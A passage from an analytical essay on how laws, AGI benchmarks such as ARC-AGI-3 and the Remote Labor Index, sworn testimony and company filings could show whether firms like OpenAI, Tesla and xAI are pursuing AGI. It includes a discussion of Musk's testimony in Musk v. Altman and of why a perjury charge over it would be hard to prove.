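A ban like this would give companies a strong reason to deny having AGI. Brockman's remark that "we're there" was good publicity in September 2026, but a prosecutor could have quoted it in court if the ban had been law. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it had no bill number when its sponsors announced it.

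### Laws that avoid the term

Other lawmakers regulate broad or powerful models without asking whether they are AGI. The European Union's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", roughly those that can competently do a wide range of tasks, however the developer markets them. California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish safety information. Basumallik and colleagues cite lawmakers in the two states as examples of those who chose not to set performance standards that might soon be out of date.

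These laws cover developers who have never thought about AGI and those who deny any interest in it. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst's complaint that such tests are arbitrary applies to a compute threshold, but the consequences are much milder if a company that crosses it has to do more paperwork rather than shut down.

The laws provide only indirect evidence about AGI. A regulator may learn that a company has trained a large general model, but not why. A company could also stay below a compute threshold by finding a way to train an equally capable model using less compute.

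### The same rules applied to a "product assistant"

Suppose an online retailer called Tolliver trains a broad model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It calls the model a product assistant and uses it to help shoppers choose kettles. The model can also do most desk work about as well as an ordinary office worker and can work alone for days, but it cannot modify itself. Tolliver's managers sincerely say they have no interest in AGI.

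The Charter imposes no duty on Tolliver, because only OpenAI made the promise. Tolliver's model could still oblige OpenAI to act. The model does not yet outperform people at most valuable work, but it may be close, and calling it a product assistant does not change whether it meets the Charter's definition. However, Tolliver has published nothing about safety, so OpenAI could reasonably decide that it is not "safety-conscious" and keep competing. OpenAI might also not notice the model, since few people would expect a kettle shop to be developing AGI.

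Suppose Tolliver had copied the promise into its own charter. If another company came close to AGI, Tolliver's managers could say they had never been competing to build it and so had nothing to stop. They would be telling the truth about their aims while continuing to train a larger model every year.

Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, Tolliver's model appears to meet the first two conditions for superintelligence. The third is doubtful because the model cannot modify itself. A government lawyer might reply that it could "easily be modified" to do so if an engineer gave it access to its own training code, a claim experts could dispute for months.

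In the meantime, Tolliver would have to comply with the U.S. Senate bill because it trained the assistant with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would apply regardless of what Tolliver called the model or wanted to build. If Tolliver released the assistant and refused to take part in testing for 90 days, the fines would be at least $90 million. But if it had trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have had none of these duties, even if the model met all three conditions for superintelligence.

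The Sanders and Casar ban would also cover the cheaper model, because its definition depends on what a system can do. The model matches office workers but doesn't surpass them, so Tolliver would probably be breaking the law if the final text said "match or exceed", but perhaps not if it said only "exceed". Prosecutors would also have to prove what the model could do.

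## Can tests settle whether a system is AGI?

Prosecutors would have to test Tolliver's product assistant to prove what it could do. Researchers have built several tests of how close a system is to AGI, but the tests measure different things. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has come close to a perfect score on one of them and failed about four-fifths of another.

### Scoring a model like a person

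*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It proposes a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The score covers abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of ability tests.

The score has ten components, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. The researchers split each component into narrower abilities with their own weights. Within reasoning, for instance, working out a rule from examples is worth 4% and planning 1%. Graders test the model on each ability and add up the marks.

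GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Nobody appears to have published a score for Astra.

Hendrycks and his colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable and that a single total can mislead. A model could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging itself, because a high score in one area can hide a zero in another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them up, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

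The weights don't affect whether a system reaches 100%, since that requires full marks in everything, but the choice of grader does. The researchers describe the tasks and leave people to mark the answers themselves, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. A company whose model got 97% from one grader and 100% from another could choose which to quote. The standard is also high for a person, since 100% represents mastery of every area tested, and plenty of well-educated adults would probably fall short in at least one.

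### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI tests and competitions, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest test, a collection of small video games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal and has to work them out by pressing keys or clicking on cells and seeing what changes.

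To score a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an AI that finished the first three levels as efficiently as the person and then got stuck would score 40%.

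The test counts only actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. Astra was much less cost-efficient than people. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 a game before bonuses.

The foundation says people can solve all of the games. It tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for the test only if at least two finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's records to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. A model can therefore score below 50% and still do as well as the average tester.

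The other 110 games are private, to stop developers from training models on them. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, the model correctly used the puzzles' code for matching numbers to colours, although nobody had given it that code. The foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training.

Researchers disagree about what the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results depend on perception, not planning. The foundation had concluded that perception was not limiting the models, because some could solve a game in the same format once people gave them the right strategy. If the paper is right, a low score might show only that a model has trouble seeing the board.

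### Paid work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, measured something closer to the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter. They collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and half had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as being at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

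The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for Astra.

These figures are percentages of a particular set of projects, not of the economy. The researchers left out physical labour, back-end programming, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

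The index also compares one system with many specialists. Mazeika and colleagues contrast this with the Hendrycks score, which compares a system with a single educated adult. An architect would fail most of the index's projects too, since they include animating an advertisement and designing an engagement ring. Astra's 21% is therefore good evidence that it cannot replace the freelance workforce, but weak evidence that it is less capable than an individual person.

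The choice of judge can greatly change the result. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%. Some faults are visible only when a judge opens the files in professional software. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude.

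### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman's "I do think we're there" was a personal view. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, he did not define AGI but said that people might eventually see the model as its arrival. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to decide whether the model met the definition.

Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that his post also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Huang had also said in March that AGI had "already been achieved", according to Kahn. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 that month, so he evidently was not relying on that test.

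The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had proposed. They had said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence that a system was general. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, objecting that he had already helped write one definition of AGI and that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence.

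On 10 September, a week after the claims, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. OpenAI had reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Much of the evidence needed to assess the claims did not exist. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the other measures, and for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

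### Astra's two scores

The main evidence for Astra's generality was its score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same private games. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers.

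OpenAI had complained in July about the harness, ARC Prize's test software. It found that the harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

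In September ARC Prize tested Astra with the standard harness and with OpenAI's settings. Under the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings it reached 99.9%. The gap was larger when ARC Prize set the model to low reasoning effort, where it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with OpenAI's settings.

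The higher score is probably the better measure of what Astra can do. Human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model without that memory is at a disadvantage. ARC Prize originally kept special harnesses out of its official scores because developers could build strategies for particular games into them. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no strategy for the games, and any developer can use them.

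The standard harness is still useful for comparing models. Astra scored 62.7% on it and Sol scored 7.8%, a large improvement in one generation. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own coverage did this too.

ARC Prize also found that, with OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It called this a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

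### Which definitions Astra meets

The table below applies five definitions of AGI to these results.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Any general system, including the first large language models (Agüera y Arcas) | It handles language, mathematics, software and games | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's 2023 levels | Chatbots already counted as "emerging" AGI in 2023 | Yes at the lowest level, uncertain above it |
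| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | 62.7% or 99.9% on unfamiliar games | Not established |
| Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score | Unknown |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | About 21% of freelance projects, with physical work untested | Probably not |

Brockman's remark is hardest to defend under his own company's Charter. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, which may be unusually hard for a language model. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her own employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model Brockman was talking about.

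The results are so uneven that some observers no longer give a yes-or-no answer. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was superhuman at some mental tasks but worse than almost everyone at others, and concluded that it was not yet AGI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that by November the business professor Ethan Mollick was calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Todd and Mollick describe much the same unevenness, although the models had improved in the meantime.

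### What a score shows about a denial

Suppose that Tolliver's product assistant had Astra's scores. The company could truthfully tell a regulator that the assistant fails four out of five freelance projects and is therefore nowhere near AGI. It could also truthfully tell investors that the assistant has a nearly perfect score on a leading test of general intelligence. To report a lower score on the games, Tolliver could use the standard harness and set the reasoning effort to low, which would give 17.5%.

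A low score is much easier to produce than a high one. If the questions are private and the judges independent, a model can hardly score 99.9% without being good at the test, but it can score 17.5% either because it is weak or because somebody gave it too little memory, time or money. To avoid underestimating models, the Center for AI Safety gives them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. A company that denies having AGI has no reason to do the same.

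Tests are better at disproving a denial than at supporting one. An outsider who gets a high score from a company's model has shown that the model has at least that much ability, but a low score that the company measured and published itself shows very little. Published scores can also change. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found five altered figures. The published rate at which Astra invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said most results vary by a few percentage points between runs.

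A test score does not show what a company was trying to build. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI was openly developing AGI. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness, and the company's goal had not changed.

How a model got its score might reveal more about a company's intent than the score itself. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading developers' models were trained on material like its earlier puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". A company that had ordered a million practice puzzles for a test of progress towards AGI would find it awkward to deny any interest in AGI. But the evidence would be in its orders and emails. The score alone would not distinguish it from a company whose training data happened to include puzzles from the web.

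### Tests agreed in advance

Companies would lose much of this freedom if they had to commit to a test before they knew the results. Wendy Hall's proposal for globally agreed metrics would have this effect, and Marcus and Brundage did something similar when they published their ten tasks and the pass mark of eight. A company could replace "we are not building AGI" with a promise not to train any model that scores above a certain level on a named test. An outsider with access to its models could then catch it breaking the promise without having to define intelligence.

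The promise would have to specify much more than the name of the test. If the limit were 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would score well below it with one harness and far above it with the other. The parties would need to agree on the harness, the reasoning effort and the budget, and also on the judges for a test like the Remote Labor Index. The questions would have to be private, and someone other than the company would have to run the test. Microsoft and OpenAI published none of these details for their expert panel.

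*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* objects that a bad measure of intelligence is worse than none, just as counting a person's smiles would be a poor way to study happiness. That is a fair warning to scientists, but a promise needs only a measure that both sides accept. Drivers can break a speed limit even though it does not define dangerous driving. As with limits on training data, however, a company can comply while its models become more capable in ways that the test does not cover.

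It is also hard to choose a limit that will still make sense a year later. In March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a promise to stay below 50% would have looked like a promise to stay far from AGI. OpenAI would have broken it by September with a model that the test's designers do not call AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation expects to keep replacing its tests as AI improves, because it wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. That suits research, but a company bound by a promise would need to know whether a new test replaced the old one in that promise, and who could decide.

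## What sworn testimony can establish: Musk on Tesla and AGI

In April 2026, Elon Musk denied that Tesla, his car company, was pursuing AGI. He named no test or definition, so his denial gave outsiders less to check than a company's promise to stay below a test score would. But he was under oath, and an opposing lawyer who had his earlier statements questioned him about the denial the same day.

### The post and the testimony

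On 4 March 2026 Musk wrote on X, his social network, that "Tesla will be one of the companies to make AGI". He said it would probably be the first to make it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form", presumably meaning robots that can handle physical objects. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus.

Eight weeks later, on 29 April, Musk testified in federal court in Oakland, California, in Musk v. Altman, his lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders. His own lawyer questioned him first. According to AIChief's *Tesla is not pursuing AGI*, which reposts The Verge's live coverage, Musk said that Tesla was "not directly competitive with OpenAI". He said it was working on "real-world AI" for driving, "literally just trying to make the car drive from A to B safely". He also said that his AI company, xAI, was pursuing AGI but had only a few hundred people, compared with OpenAI's several thousand.

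William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, opened his cross-examination by attacking this account and produced the March post. Musk answered that Tesla would probably make AGI in the long term but was not making it now, according to AIChief's *Is Tesla really not working on AGI?*, another repost. He later testified again that Tesla was not currently working on AGI (Lopatto, 2026).

Reports differ on Musk's exact words. Wilkins (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Got Badly Humiliated in Court*, quotes him as saying "Tesla is not pursuing AGI". Electrek's *Musk’s AI empire is unraveling* (2026) reports that he answered "No" when asked whether Tesla had any concrete plans to pursue AGI. He may have said both at different moments, and only the official transcript could settle it.

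The wording matters because the versions deny different things. A company with no concrete plans to build AGI may still aim to build it, and a company that is not making AGI now may have been researching it for years. "Not pursuing" is the broadest denial, since it seems to cover both the aim and the work.

Wilkins and Electrek both treat the post and the testimony as a flat contradiction. They may be right, but both statements could be true in several ways, and Tesla's conduct fits some of them better than others.

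### Could both statements be true?

Musk explained the two statements as a matter of timing. They don't formally conflict, because "will be" refers to the future and "is not pursuing" to the present. But a hospital that plans to be among the first to offer a new operation can say it doesn't offer it now, while it could hardly say it isn't pursuing the operation if its surgeons are already practising it. Musk's statement on cross-examination that Tesla was not making AGI now is therefore easier to defend than the broader denial that Tesla was pursuing it.

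Tesla was doing more than teaching cars to drive. In its quarterly report for January to March 2026, Tesla (2026) describes Optimus as "a general purpose, autonomous humanoid robot" and says the company is preparing for large-scale production. Tesla was also expanding Cortex, its computer clusters in Texas for training AI, and expected capital spending of more than $25 billion that year, driven by its AI projects. In its next quarterly update, Tesla reported that it had removed the Model S and Model X production lines at its factory in Fremont, California, and begun construction for Optimus. None of this establishes that Tesla was pursuing AGI, but a juror who heard only about getting a car "from A to B" would not have known about the robot work.

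The timing explanation works best if Musk expects AGI to emerge from work with another purpose, as it did at Larkspur, the invented translation company. Tesla's engineers might try to build a robot that folds laundry and find that the robot needs something like general intelligence to work in other people's houses. Musk could then predict AGI without aiming at it. However, a chief executive who publicly predicts the result and continues the work cannot easily call it an accident.

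Musk might instead have meant a division of labour, in which xAI builds the intelligence and Tesla builds the bodies. According to Electrek, xAI told investors in January 2026 that it wanted to "develop self-sufficient AI to power robots like Tesla's Optimus". On 11 March, a week after the post, Musk confirmed a joint project called "Digital Optimus", which would bring xAI's Grok model into Tesla's products. The two companies had grown closer since 2024, when Musk said that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI".

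Tesla had also put $2 billion into xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and Tesla ended up with less than 1% of SpaceX. A holding that small does not make xAI's research Tesla's own. Tesla says accounting rules presume it to have "significant influence" over SpaceX, but that is much weaker than directing its research. The joint project is better evidence because Tesla would be working on the product, although a company that puts another company's model into its robots could still say it was only a customer.

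This division of labour would explain the testimony well, but it fits the post badly. Musk named Tesla in the post, and if xAI supplied the intelligence, most people would say that xAI had made AGI.

If the question was about "concrete plans", Musk could have answered "No" while still hoping that Tesla would build AGI, since a company can hold an ambition for years without giving it a budget or a team. Tesla did have concrete plans for a general-purpose robot, including somewhere to build it. Whether those were also plans for AGI depends on how much the robot must be able to do. "General purpose" could describe a machine that repeats a dozen factory tasks, which would not count as AGI under the definitions OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. It could also describe a machine that could take up most jobs after a spoken explanation, which would come close to the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

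Musk may also have meant different things by "AGI" on X and in court. In the post, he described AGI with a body. On the stand, he contrasted "real-world AI" with OpenAI's business, as if AGI meant software like ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale similarly leaves out physical tasks. But when Savitt confronted him with the post, Musk reportedly accepted that Tesla would probably achieve what it described and disputed only the timing, which makes it less likely that he had been using the word in a different sense.

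Timing is therefore the most plausible way to reconcile the two statements, though it requires a narrow reading of "pursuing". Musk is at least as likely to have oversold Tesla's prospects to an online audience that included its shareholders, or to have played them down for a jury. Tesla's public conduct doesn't rule out either.

### Why OpenAI's lawyers cared about Tesla

Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of a charity. OpenAI argued that he was a competitor who wanted to slow it down and help xAI (Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026). Savitt implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Sam Altman later testified that Musk had launched a rival and tried to poach OpenAI's staff (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's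 accusations*, 2026). If Tesla was also pursuing AGI, Musk had two companies competing to build it.

Musk's denial was of limited help to him because he had already admitted that xAI was pursuing AGI. He played that down as well, calling xAI one of several companies pursuing it and probably not the one that would win, as Robertson (2026) reported from the courtroom.

Older evidence suggests that Musk once saw Tesla as a competitor in AI. In 2017, while he sat on OpenAI's board, he recruited one of its researchers, Andrej Karpathy, to run Tesla's self-driving work. He told a Tesla vice president by email that OpenAI's people would want to kill him for it. When he left the board in 2018, he publicly cited a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, according to Electrek. Robertson describes messages from the same period in which Musk gave OpenAI almost no chance against Google DeepMind, especially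 if he concentrated on AI at Tesla. This is fair evidence that Tesla and OpenAI competed for researchers at the time, but it has little bearing on what Tesla's engineers were trying to build nine years later.

The answer probably mattered most for its effect on Musk's credibility. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Savitt only had to show the jurors that Musk had described Tesla differently on X than he did to them, without proving that Tesla was pursuing AGI.

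### The shareholders' suit over xAI

Musk had a second reason to be careful about describing Tesla as an AGI company. In May and June 2024, three groups of Tesla shareholders filed derivative suits against him and the company's directors in Delaware. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually because its directors will not. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Tesla's Texas Forum Bylaw* reports that the shareholders accused Musk of, among other things, usurping corporate opportunities related to xAI. Electrek reports that shareholders also accused him of diverting thousands of Nvidia chips and key employees from Tesla to xAI.

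Under Delaware law, an officer may not take for himself a business opportunity that belongs to the company. In the leading case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a firm that made sweets and syrups had acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself, and the court made him hand it over to the firm. The shareholders similarly argue that if building general AI was already part of Tesla's business, Musk should have offered Tesla the opportunity before he founded xAI in 2023.

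The post supports the shareholders' case and the testimony supports Musk's. Neither would decide the matter, because a court would care mainly about what Tesla was doing, and could have done, in 2023. Musk and the other directors have called the whole lawsuit "a laundry list of disagreements" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025)).

No court had considered the merits of the three shareholder suits by the time Musk testified. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David had dismissed them all on 13 April 2026 because Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas and adopted a bylaw requiring shareholders to bring such suits there. Tesla's shareholders approved the move a few hours after the last suit was filed (Foley, *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse”*, 2026). The plaintiffs argued that they had followed the bylaws in force when they sued, but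 David held that a later bylaw could still apply, particularly because Tesla had announced it beforehand.

The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May (Price, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*, 2026). If they lose, they would have to start again in Texas, which has made corporate cases far harder to bring (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026). This lawsuit, the only one in which Tesla's AI ambitions are directly relevant, may therefore end before anyone has to produce documents about them.

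### Why a perjury charge would be hard to prove

Electrek describes Musk as "facing perjury charges" when he gave his answer, apparently meaning only that lying under oath would have been a crime. Under US federal law, a false statement is perjury only if the witness knew it was false, or at least did not believe it, and if it was material, meaning that it could have influenced the court's decision.

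A statement can also mislead without being false. The leading case is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). At a hearing, a creditor's lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that "the company" had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he did not mention that he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because everything he had said was literally true. It was up to the lawyer to notice that Bronston had not answered the question and to ask it again.

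Musk's reported answers were more direct than Bronston's. If "Tesla is not pursuing AGI" was false and he knew it, the *Bronston* decision would not protect him. It would protect him if the statement was true on a narrow reading, even if the jury found it misleading, and "no concrete plans" would be easier still to defend. Earlier that day he had told the court, "I try to be as literal as possible," and said that nobody needed to read between his lines (The Ringer). Given *Bronston*, a lawyer might have taken that as a reason to look for what his answers left unsaid.

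The larger difficulty is the meaning of "AGI". In the 1950s, US prosecutors accused Owen Lattimore, a scholar of Asia, of perjury for telling a Senate subcommittee that he had not been a "follower of the Communist line". A federal judge dismissed the charge in 1955. He reasoned that a questioner and a witness could not be sure they meant the same thing by the phrase unless somebody defined it when asking the question, and that a jury would have had to guess what Lattimore thought it meant.

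A jury would have the same trouble with AGI. Suppose prosecutors proved that Tesla wanted Optimus to learn any household chore from a single demonstration. Musk could reply that he understood AGI to mean a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, the definition in the 2019 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that became public at the same trial. Housework would be only a small part of that work. To convict him, prosecutors would have to show which meaning he had in mind, that Tesla was pursuing AGI in that sense, and that he knew it.

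The March post would be prosecutors' best evidence of what Musk meant, since it shows him using "AGI" for a humanoid robot only eight weeks earlier. But the post is a prediction, and he did not make it under oath. If a witness makes two sworn statements so inconsistent that one of them must be false, federal law lets prosecutors charge the witness without proving which one is false. They can't use that rule when one of the statements is a social media post.

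They would also have to show that the answer was material. It arguably was, because OpenAI's lawyers had put so much emphasis on Musk being a competitor, but the jury could reach a verdict without deciding anything about Tesla.

### The verdict

Musk had dropped his fraud claims a few days before the trial. His two remaining claims were that OpenAI's founders had breached a charitable trust and that they had unjustly enriched themselves through his donations (AI Law Wiki). The jury's role was only to advise the judge, Gonzalez Rogers. In mid-May it sided with OpenAI, and she adopted the verdict and dismissed the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal.

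One of the main disputes at the trial was whether Musk had sued too late. He had to persuade the jurors that he had discovered OpenAI's transformation only recently, for instance when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, and not in 2017 or 2018, when he was exchanging emails about turning it into a business. Neither this dispute nor the two claims concerned Tesla's research, so the verdict did not settle whether Tesla was pursuing AGI. It also doesn't show whether the jurors believed what Musk said about Tesla, since they could have rejected his claims either way.

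### What cross-examination and documents can add

Savitt did best when he had a record of something Musk had already said or done. He asked whether Musk remembered telling analysts that Tesla would build an "enormous AI-enabled robot army", and Musk said no. Savitt then read out Musk's words from the call, including his worry that shareholders might oust him after he had built it, and Musk said he supposed he had said that. Savitt also suggested that Musk's account of a 2018 OpenAI document differed from his earlier sworn testimony, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk conceded that he "did not read the fine print" of the four-page document.

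A record of what Musk said does not settle what he meant. The phrase "robot army" is alarming, but it could describe a million machines that each do one job. When confronted with the March post, Musk could still explain what he meant by it, though he could not deny writing it.

Musk's own lawyer had drawn out an account of Tesla as a company that was teaching cars to drive. Under cross-examination by Savitt, Musk said on oath that Tesla would probably make AGI eventually. This admission deserves more weight than his denial that Tesla is trying to build AGI, because OpenAI was calling him a competitor and only the denial helped his case. He had little choice but to make the admission once he was shown the post, but the testimony is still better evidence that Musk expects Tesla to build AGI than that Tesla is not trying to.

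A lawyer who wanted to check the denial would mostly avoid the word "AGI". The lawyer could instead ask whether Tesla was training one model to do tasks that nobody had shown it, what share of Cortex's computing power went to that model, and which jobs Tesla expected it to do by 2028. Those questions have definite answers, and a false answer to one of them would be much easier to prosecute than a false denial about AGI. When Savitt questioned him on other matters, Musk complained that the questions were "definitionally complex, not simple". That would have been a reasonable complaint about a question on AGI.

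Musk's answers could be checked against documents. The emails and messages in the case were mostly not written for a judge, so they show what Musk thought about AI at Tesla in 2017 more clearly than his testimony does. The equivalent evidence for 2026 would be Tesla's research plans for Optimus, its board papers and the terms of its joint project with xAI. Tesla was not a party to Musk v. Altman, and neither claim concerned its research, so OpenAI had limited grounds for demanding these documents.

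Even a complete set of documents might not settle whether Tesla is building AGI. An email that called Optimus "our AGI programme" would badly damage Musk's denial, though it might reflect only one engineer's enthusiasm. If no document mentioned AGI, that would support Musk only modestly, because Tesla could do the same work and call it robotics. The documents would also cover only the period before Tesla handed them over, and Musk has already testified that he expects the answer to change.

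## What company filings and mandatory reports reveal

OpenAI's lawyers had limited grounds for demanding Tesla's research plans, but Tesla has to publish much about its business whether or not anyone sues. Companies listed on US stock exchanges file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a company selling shares to the public for the first time files a long prospectus. Investors can sue over false statements in these documents. Laws in California and the European Union also require developers of the largest models to produce safety reports. None of these rules requires a company to say whether it is trying to build AGI, but some of the required disclosures are useful evidence.

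### Which companies mention AGI to investors

The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) counted 29 companies that had used AGI-related language in SEC filings since January 2023. Twenty-one of them started after June 2025. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk, so at least nine did neither. The count includes press releases that companies file with the SEC and, apparently, references to superintelligence, so some of the 29 may never have used the term "AGI".

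Of 515 companies in two leading share indexes, 437 mentioned AI in the annual reports they filed in 2026, but only Meta used AGI-related language. It defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence. In an earnings release Meta filed in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors, "I'm excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone in the world."

Alphabet, Microsoft and Tesla belong to the same indexes, so by this count their 2026 annual reports did not mention AGI. Yet Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that pursuing research into general AI was "part of the agreement" when Google bought the laboratory, according to Aguirre. The term's absence from a company's annual report is therefore almost no evidence of that company's aims. Tesla's report also came out before Musk's post of 4 March, so it could not have reflected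 anything he announced there.

Microsoft's silence about the AGI clause's definition mattered more to investors. Its shareholders could not read the definition until May 2026, when the clause apparently no longer mattered.

### What SpaceX disclosed about xAI

SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, filed an amended prospectus on 1 June 2026, about a month after Musk testified that xAI was pursuing AGI. He had also said that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with its Grok 5 model (Teslarati, *Elon Musk says xAI has a chance to reach AGI*). The glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines "lunar mass driver" and "Kardashev Type II" (a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star), but has no entry for AGI. SpaceX describes the purpose of Grok as "truth-seeking".

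SpaceX's description of its AI work is more revealing. The company expected to train models with "multiple trillions of parameters" and thought this could bring a step change in their overall intelligence. With Tesla, it was developing Macrohard, a platform of AI agents meant to imitate anything a person does on a computer and to "create a fully AI-operated software company". The top level of OpenAI's five-level scale is a system that can do the work of an entire organisation. SpaceX also estimated that AI applications for businesses could be a $22.7 trillion market, which would be hard to reach unless AI does a large share of the world's office work.

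SpaceX reports AI as a separate part of the company, so investors could see that it put $7.7 billion into AI equipment and buildings in the first three months of 2026, more than seven times what it put into its rocket business. Tesla has long divided its accounts into only cars and energy, so a reader cannot tell how much it spends on Optimus.

A prospectus can leave out facts that would help an outsider judge a research programme. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group complained to the SEC that SpaceX had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders.

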